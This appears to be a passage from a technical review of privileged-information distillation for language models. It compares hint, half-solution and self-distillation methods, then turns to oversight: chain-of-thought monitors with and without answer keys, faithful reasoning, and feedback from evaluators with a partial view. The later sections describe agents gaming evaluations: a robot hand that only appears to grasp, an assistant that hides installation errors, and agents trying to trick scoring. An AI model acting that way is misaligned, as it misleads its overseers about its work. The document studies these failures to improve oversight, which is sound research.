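With language models, the teacher's prompt is the easiest thing to change. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of privileged text while training Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. GPT-5.4 wrote the hints. The paper reports scores on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, and LiveBench, a broad test of general ability.

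| Privileged text | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Step-by-step hints, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Step-by-step hints, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summary of the hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |

Using the final answer as privileged text made the student worse than using no privileged text, while hints that broke the problem into steps without carrying them out helped a great deal. Adding the working to those hints removed the benefit. This fits the averaging argument, since a student could think of a sensible plan by itself but cannot know the result of a calculation it has not done. It also agrees with the finding in *Is More Privileged Information Better?* that showing a teacher only a solution's structure led to fewer references to an unseen solution.

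The ranking does not always hold. Kaur and colleagues found that, in models that write long chains of thought, the final answer did less harm than a whole solution. When Yu and colleagues trained vision models, the final answer was slightly better than no privileged input (64.6 compared with 63.2 on one test), and labelled boxes around the relevant objects worked best. The paper reports no repeated runs for these comparisons. What seems to be the same no-hint condition scored 39.4 on LiveBench in one experiment and 38.3 in another, so differences of a point or two mean little. The ten-point gain from hints is much less likely to be noise.

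### Separating ability from information

These scores all come from DOPD, short for Dual On-policy Distillation, which also controls how strongly the student copies each token. A larger teacher with hints differs from its student in both ability and information, and only the difference in ability is something the student can hope to learn. DOPD therefore shows the hints to a copy of the student as well. For each token $y_n$ in the student's answer, with $p$ for the hints, it calculates

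$$A_n = \big|\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_n \mid x, p, y_{<n}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_n \mid x, p, y_{<n})\big|$$

Both models have the same information here, so a large $A_n$ suggests a difference in ability. The training program compares it with the average and chooses what the student should copy:

| Difference with hints | Which model favours the token | What the student copies | Weight |
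|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Teacher | Teacher, over the whole vocabulary | 1 |
| Large | Student | Its own predictions with hints | 0.6 |
| Small | Both | Teacher, over the likeliest tokens | 0.6 |
| Small | Neither | Its own predictions with hints | 0.3 |

To test the idea behind $A_n$, the researchers ran ordinary distillation without the 20% of tokens where $A_n$ was largest. This removed about half the improvement after 100 steps. Leaving out a random 20%, or the 20% with the smallest differences, had almost no effect.

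Averaged over eight tests, the student scored 39.1 before training, 43.9 after ordinary distillation without hints, and 51.4 with DOPD, compared with 52.8 for the teacher. DOPD needed both hints and selective copying to achieve this. On LiveBench, ordinary distillation scored 40.9, hints alone 41.3, selective copying alone 39.4, and both together 49.8.

DOPD requires an extra pass through the student for every answer, as well as hints that have been written and checked. GPT-5.4 wrote and checked the hints for these experiments, and it may have contributed knowledge that neither the teacher nor the student had. The rules for choosing between the four cases are also rough. For example, a large $A_n$ may mean only that the teacher and student prefer different wording.

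### Half a solution as an anchor

Zhang keeps the worked solution but limits how far its ending can pull the student. His method, AR-OPD (Anchored Residual On-Policy Distillation), processes each of the student's answers with two teachers. One sees the first half of the solution, without the final answer, and its distribution $q_{\text{half}}$ serves as an anchor that the student can plausibly reach. The other sees everything. The target for the student is

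$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}) - C$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term in brackets is the remainder, the change that comes from seeing the rest of the solution. At $\lambda = 0$ the student copies the half-informed teacher, and at $\lambda = 1$ the fully informed one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the half-informed teacher gives the first 20% while the fully informed one gives it 90%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the target gives it 68%.

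One measurement supports treating the first half of the solution as the safer guide. Zhang tested how well each teacher's preference for an answer, relative to the student's, predicted whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the teacher that saw the first half scored 0.766 and the one that saw the whole solution scored 0.779. The remainder alone scored 0.585, so nearly all the solution's information about correctness was already in its first half.

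Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math, code, chemistry and medicine. Across seven tests, the model averaged 58.2 before training, 65.2 with the half-informed teacher, 67.9 with the fully informed one and 70.3 with AR-OPD. The end of the solution therefore helped, but it helped more when its influence was reduced.

The size of this advantage depends on the choice of $\lambda$. AR-OPD's two math scores in that average are 74.6 on MATH500 and 57.5 on AMC23. In a separate comparison of settings, it reached the MATH500 score at $\lambda = 0.8$ and the AMC23 score at $\lambda = 0.6$, but no single setting reached both. At 0.6, it scored 71.6 on MATH500, hardly better than the 71.0 of full imitation. Developers who had to fix $\lambda$ in advance would probably see a smaller gain.

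The 21.7% reduction in leakage also rests on small numbers, a fall from 23 cases to 18 at the end of training. The average over 21 checkpoints fell further, from 12.95 to 7.52, which is better evidence that the effect is real. AR-OPD needs two teacher passes per answer instead of one.

### Why a wrong reference can still teach

The methods using hints, halves and anchors all rest on the assumption that the content of the privileged text matters. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) tested this by interrupting a model's answers at points between 10% and 90% of their length, then having the same model continue with different material in its prompt. The table shows how often the model reached the correct answer, split by whether the original attempt had failed or succeeded.

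| Material in the prompt | Failed, 1.7B | Failed, 4B | Succeeded, 1.7B | Succeeded, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Correct solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution with the answer removed | 59% | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |
| Empty space for a solution | 37% | 41% | 94% | 96% |

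On failed attempts, the correct solution raised the smaller model's success rate from 37% to 77%, while an unrelated solution did not help. However, Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues (2026) in which a teacher that saw the solution to a different problem still improved its student. Hossain and colleagues' own method, OASIS, usually shows the teacher one of the student's failed attempts, and its students improve more than those of OPSD, whose teacher sees the correct solution.

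These findings are compatible because the table measures what helps a teacher finish a problem, while the training results measure what a student can learn from the teacher. On a failed attempt, the teacher recovers by using a solution that the student will never have. A student that copies the teacher there runs into the same averaging problem as in the van example. On a successful attempt, the student was already on course, so the teacher hardly needs the reference. Hossain and colleagues measured how much changing the reference changes the teacher's predictions, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap). Along successful attempts, replacing the correct solution with a failed attempt changed the predictions by only 0.065, and replacing it with an empty reference changed them by 0.051. A teacher with a wrong reference can therefore train the student about as well as one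 with a correct reference if the student's attempt is sound.

This suggests choosing the attempts more carefully than the references. OPSD trains on whatever the student writes. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 28% of those attempts ended in a correct answer, and 62% reached the length limit without an answer. OASIS samples eight attempts at each problem, checks the final answers, and trains on the shortest correct attempt. It uses the same loss as OPSD and does not require worked solutions.

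Averaged over three math contests, OPSD improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model by 3.05 points, the 4-billion model by 1.98 and the 8-billion model by 0.14. OASIS improved each of them by between 3.2 and 3.8 points, but it uses 512 attempts per training step, compared with 32 for OPSD. OASIS also trains on finished answers, so some of its advantage may come from showing the student how to finish, regardless of what information the teacher sees.

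### How much the reference itself contributes

Much of the difference between teacher and student in OPSD comes from thinking mode and the prompt's instructions rather than from the solution. Hossain and colleagues changed the student's prompt into the teacher's one part at a time and measured how far each change moved the model's predictions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, switching on thinking mode accounted for 55% of the difference, the instructions around the solution for 15%, and the solution itself for 30%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the solution accounted for only 17%. The exact shares may depend on the order of the changes, but they support the suspicion that the original OPSD students gained partly by picking up the longer reasoning of a teacher in thinking mode.

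Even within that share, the answer seems to matter more than the reasoning for the larger model. Some solutions still contained the answer elsewhere in the text after it was removed. On the remaining problems, the reasoning alone raised recovery from failed attempts by 13 points for the smaller model and 1 point for the larger. The awkward prompt may hide some of the reasoning's benefit, since an empty reference lowered the larger model's success from 50% to 41%. Still, the larger model gained 9 points from the answer alone, which is the part of a solution that a student is least able to reproduce.

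OPSD caps how much each vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss, which also blocks much of what the student could learn from the reference. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%. The token's contribution is $0.7 \log(0.7/0.2)$, or about 0.88, far above the cap of 0.05 that Hossain and colleagues examined. Once a contribution exceeds the cap, raising the token's probability no longer lowers the loss, while the terms for other tokens still push it down. The student then becomes slightly less likely to write the token its teacher prefers. In their measurements, the cap removed 94% to 97% of the teacher's positive signal.

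These measurements add to the doubts that *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* and *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* raised about showing the teacher a solution. The clearest evidence that privileged content can help comes from DOPD's hints, which describe a plan the student could have made without them.

Removing the correct solution is a disadvantage on problems that are too hard for the student. If all of the student's eight attempts fail, OASIS normally learns nothing from the problem. A reference solution would have helped most on these problems, and a student that trains only on its own successes has to wait until it solves one by chance.

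## What an overseer can learn from a rich simulator

A student never had the true state, so it loses no information when it leaves the simulator, but its overseer does. An overseer is a person or program that judges whether an agent behaves as it should. In the simulator, it can look up the position of any pedestrian hidden behind a van. Once the car is on a real street, the overseer has little more information than the car does.

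| | Training | Testing in the simulator | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | True state | True state, if anyone runs it for comparison | Not in use |
| Student | Observations | Observations | Observations |
| Reward | Often computed from the true state | The same calculation, used as a score | Usually none |
| Overseer | True state | True state | Recordings, the agent's reports, visible outcomes |

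The same pattern holds for language models. In Penaloza et al., the teacher sees a stronger model's successful tool calls, the student is tested without them, and a program scores the result. A real shop has no such program, so a wrong refund could go unnoticed until a customer complained.

Some overseers still have access to privileged information in a few cases after deployment. A manufacturer can leave lidar on a few cars, and a company can pay experts to check one answer in a thousand. These samples help estimate how often the agent fails, but they rarely include any particular failure as it happens.

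### What the true state makes possible

The most obvious benefit is exact scoring. A recording may not show whether a car passed 10 or 30 centimetres from a pedestrian, but the simulator measures the distance. Near misses are much more common than collisions, so an overseer who can count them needs far fewer episodes to find a dangerous habit.

The overseer can also check what the agent says. If the car reports that nobody is behind the van, the overseer can check the simulator's state to see whether that is true. Over thousands of episodes, the car's reports with 95% confidence should be right 95% of the time.

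A simulator can also replay a scene with one hidden variable changed, which can't be done on a real street. If the program reuses the same random numbers and only adds a pedestrian, any difference in the outcome comes from the pedestrian.

All this depends on a scoring system that the agent cannot influence. In August 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that agents in one evaluation had tried to learn how the scoring worked and to trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

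Even a perfectly accurate failure rate doesn't measure whether anyone would have noticed the failures without the true state. Suppose two cars each fail in 1% of simulated episodes. One stops in the middle of the road, which any recording shows. The other passes within centimetres of people its camera never captured, so its recordings look normal. On real streets, the overseer would hear about the first car's fault within days but might learn about the second's only after an accident.

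To tell these cars apart, a second reviewer could judge the same simulated episodes from the recordings alone. Comparing those judgements with the simulator's true state would show what share of each car's failures the overseer could expect to catch in deployment.

### Monitors with and without the answer

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one language model reads another's written reasoning and flags problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three leading models. Physicists checked most of them for false steps, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. In total, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

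Eight monitors then judged the solutions with and without access to the correct answer. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Random guessing would score 50%. Access to the correct answer raised balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%.

Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which the monitors flagged 29.9 points more often. They flagged faulty solutions with right answers 8.3 points less often (95% interval from 19.6 points less to 3.0 more), so there is no evidence that the answer helped them check the reasoning itself.

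The researchers then left each solution unchanged and swapped the answer that the monitor believed to be correct. When seven monitors were given a faulty solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, they flagged the solution 65.9 points less often than with the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than with no answer. When they were given a false answer that disagreed with a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58.0 points more often. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in a middle step of the derivation.

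An overseer who tested these monitors with the answer key would therefore greatly overestimate how well they perform without it. The evidence about right answers with faulty reasoning is weaker, because it comes from only 24 cases and the lead author decided the labels of 16. Physics mistakes may also differ from deliberate misbehaviour. Unlike a simulator's record of its own objects, an answer key can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

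The true state can still help build a monitor that later works without it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) develops a scoring guide by comparing judgements of whole agent runs with a program's record of the outcomes. The guide then stays fixed and no longer needs that record. But the monitor is then also a kind of student, so it could pick up cues that indicate success only in the simulator.

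### Four tests of the student

| Test | Worrying result | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the observations and change the hidden state | Confident claims that are false in one of the two scenes | Apparently not; an inference from the theory |
| Mask the evidence and count abstentions | The student still answers | Yes, with vision models |
| Plot confidence against visibility | Confidence stays high as the view gets worse | Apparently not; an inference from the theory |
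| Score the student apart from the teacher | The student scores far below the teacher | Yes, routinely |

If two scenes produce identical observations, the student's action probabilities must also be identical. If the probabilities differ, the simulator is leaking the hidden state, perhaps through a rendering fault, and earlier test scores are unreliable. If they match, the overseer can score the same action in both scenes. For example, driving past a van may be harmless in one scene and kill somebody in the other. A list of the pairs with large differences in score shows where the student is acting without knowing whether the action is safe.

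An overseer can use the same pairs to test the student's reports. "The road is clear" is false in one of the scenes, and the student can't tell which from its observations. Whether the claim is reasonable depends on how common each scene is. It may be reasonable if one in ten thousand such scenes has a pedestrian, but it isn't reasonable at the van, where the chance of a pedestrian is 57%.

In a variant, the overseer also changes the picture, first adding a pedestrian with the moving shadow, then adding the shadow alone, then repainting the van. A student that uses real evidence should brake for the shadow in both cases and ignore the paint, but if it brakes for white vans, it has learned a shortcut.

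Dai and colleagues ran the masking test on vision models distilled from a magnified view. These models declined to answer much less often than the model they started from. A model that always declined would get a perfect score on this test, so an overseer also needs to know how often a model declines when the evidence is visible.

The results also show that improvement in one behavior does not guarantee improvement in another. Teaching the student when and where to zoom restored most of its use of the zoom tool, but not its tendency to abstain when the evidence was masked. When given no image, the retrained model still answered "yes" to 12.8% of questions about what the image contained, compared with 2.8% for the original model.

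Masking is all or nothing, but a plot of the student's confidence against visibility would cover the cases in between. Suppose the car's camera picks up no shadow under the van. The correct probability of a pedestrian is 4.5% with a clean lens, 7.4% if mud hides half of all shadows, and 10% if it hides them all. A simulator can calculate these figures, and the overseer can compare them with the student's estimates. If the student stays at 4.5% however muddy the lens is, it is treating a dirty lens as a clean one. The test should also include fog, glare and darkness, because a student may learn to allow for only the kind of obstruction it trained on.

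The student needs its own score because a teacher's score can be very misleading. Nguyen and colleagues compared two driving teachers with almost identical scores, and one produced a much better student. A low student score also doesn't show why the student did badly. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* compared teachers that saw different material, and on average students did better when the teacher saw an unrelated problem and its solution than when it saw only the right answer. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports that teachers in thinking mode improved larger students that answered without thinking mode, whether or not the teachers had the solution. To learn what the privileged information did, an overseer therefore needs a comparison student whose teacher did not have it.

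### Doubt as a warning sign

An overseer who can't see the true state can still use signs that the agent is unsure to decide where to check its answers. But a student trained by a teacher that has the solution learns to show fewer of these signs.

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and expresses doubt in 80% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Only about 7% of the answers without expressed doubt are wrong, so a reader can reasonably check the doubtful ones first. If training makes the model express doubt in only 10% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, without changing its accuracy, about 19% of the answers without expressed doubt are wrong. A reader who checked only the doubtful answers would then miss 90% of the errors.

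*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how people respond when an AI hedges. When the researchers added hedges to exactly those turns in which the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the researchers instead placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of those wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. These last two differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment provides better evidence of what ideal hedges could do than of the harm from imperfect ones.

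Some models give little warning of their errors even before distillation. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied instruction-tuned models with 7 to 15 billion parameters and found that the confidence they stated while reasoning did not reflect their errors. Inserting words of doubt at an error did make the models change course, and they could then repair it. The study leaves open whether the models failed to detect the errors or detected them but could not express this as a number. Either way, an overseer should measure how well doubt predicts errors both before and after distillation, to avoid blaming distillation for a signal that was already missing.

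A model's request to zoom can also be a sign that it finds a question difficult. After distillation, however, the vision models were slightly more inclined to zoom when they did not need to than when they did, so an overseer using these requests to find difficult questions would have done worse than by choosing at random. Training can restore at least this sign. After Dai and colleagues trained a model on when and where to look, the 72.6% of questions on which it was most inclined to zoom included 83.3% of those it got wrong without zooming.

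### Does the reasoning still show how the model got there?

A student may also learn to write reasoning that reads well but did not produce the answer. Its teacher can see the solution while writing, so the teacher can start from the conclusion and still present the steps as a derivation. Some students refer to a solution they never received, which a monitor can catch. A monitor has much less evidence when a student guesses the answer and then writes a plausible argument for it.

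The best evidence on the other side is in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026). Fu, Li and colleagues used privileged prompts to make models' reasoning more open. They gave models tasks with an added influence, such as a suggested answer or pressure to deceive. The teacher also received guidance to describe how it used or rejected that influence. The student, which did not see this guidance, learned from the teacher by copying a fixed set of its answers or by on-policy self-distillation. A third method used reinforcement learning with rewards from a monitor.

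Measuring success is difficult because a model that gives the suggested answer might have given it anyway. Let $p_1$ be how often the model gives that answer with the suggestion and $p_0$ how often it does so without. Let $d$ be the share of those answers, with the suggestion present, for which a monitor detects its influence. The share that the monitor detects among answers the suggestion actually caused, $r$, then lies between two limits:

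$$\max\left(0, \frac{d + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the suggestion raises the rate from 40% to 80%, and the monitor detects its influence in 60% of those answers, then $r$ could be anything from 20% to 100%. An earlier measure used only the upper limit, so it could make a monitor look much better than it was.

All three methods generally improved scores based on either limit across twelve kinds of task from an existing benchmark. The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained by on-policy self-distillation, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points on logic problems with suggested answers, while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

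This is good evidence that distillation from a better-informed teacher does not have to make reasoning less informative. But the privileged text contained a request for openness, and for the fixed set of answers the researchers deliberately withheld the reference answers from the teacher, so the experiment does not show what happens when the teacher has the solution. A direct test would train two students on the same problems, one with a teacher that has the solution and one with an uninformed teacher, then give both students misleading suggestions and compare how often a monitor detects the influence of those suggestions.

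### The hand that only appeared to grasp

So far the overseer has known more than the agent, at least in the simulator, but human evaluators can also know less, even during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A person watches two short clips and chooses the better one, a program fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent learns from that reward. A simulated body learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

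OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of it, so that it appeared on camera to be grasping it. The human evaluators approved, which reinforced the trick. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by making depth easier to judge.

The simulator contained the exact positions of the hand and object throughout. A reward calculated from those positions would have given the trick no credit, but the method was meant for tasks whose goals are hard to program. The agent could learn the trick without planning to deceive anyone, because some clips made its behavior look better than it was.

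### Feedback from people with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens. In their model the agent can see the full state, while the evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value in the evaluator's eyes. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates runs and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

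$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Training on the feedback maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, so it can produce a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Its apparent advantage can come only from a larger $E^+$ or a smaller $E^-$. Lang and colleagues call a larger $E^+$ deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by looking better than it is, and a smaller $E^-$ overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. They prove that at least one must occur in such a policy if the observations follow deterministically from the state.

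Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −1.2 because it is harder to repair. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. The evaluator reads only the log and believes that an empty log means a hidden failure 10% of the time and no attempt the other 90%.

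| Behaviour | True average | Average in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Feedback favours hiding the errors unless the evaluator thinks an empty log means a hidden failure at least 83% of the time. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a sceptical evaluator teaches the assistant to print a long, unwanted log.

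### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view when interpreting the feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the tests. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that test was compatible with several goals.

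That ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. In general, let $G$ be the true value of each run and $B$ the operation that averages values over the evaluator's belief. Then $G + G'$ produces the same feedback as $G$ whenever $B\,G' = 0$, so the feedback may not rule out a value function that rewards hiding errors.

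The correction also requires knowing what the evaluator believes about entire sequences of states, which is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling beliefs about a few features that people care about, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If the evaluator approves a clip because they think the hand is holding the ball, the training program can credit that approval to holding the ball instead of to what the hand actually did.

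This works only for things that the evaluator sometimes believes have happened. If they never suspect that the hand is merely in front of the ball, we cannot learn from their feedback how much they would dislike it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations together cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest building the belief model from large pretrained models, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test this.

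A simulator could help measure how often evaluators misjudge what an agent did. Human evaluators would watch simulated runs from the viewpoint they will have in deployment and say what they think happened, and the program would compare their answers with the true state. For the robot hand, this would give the share of failed grasps that people mistake for successful ones, with and without the white lines. Neither paper includes such a study.
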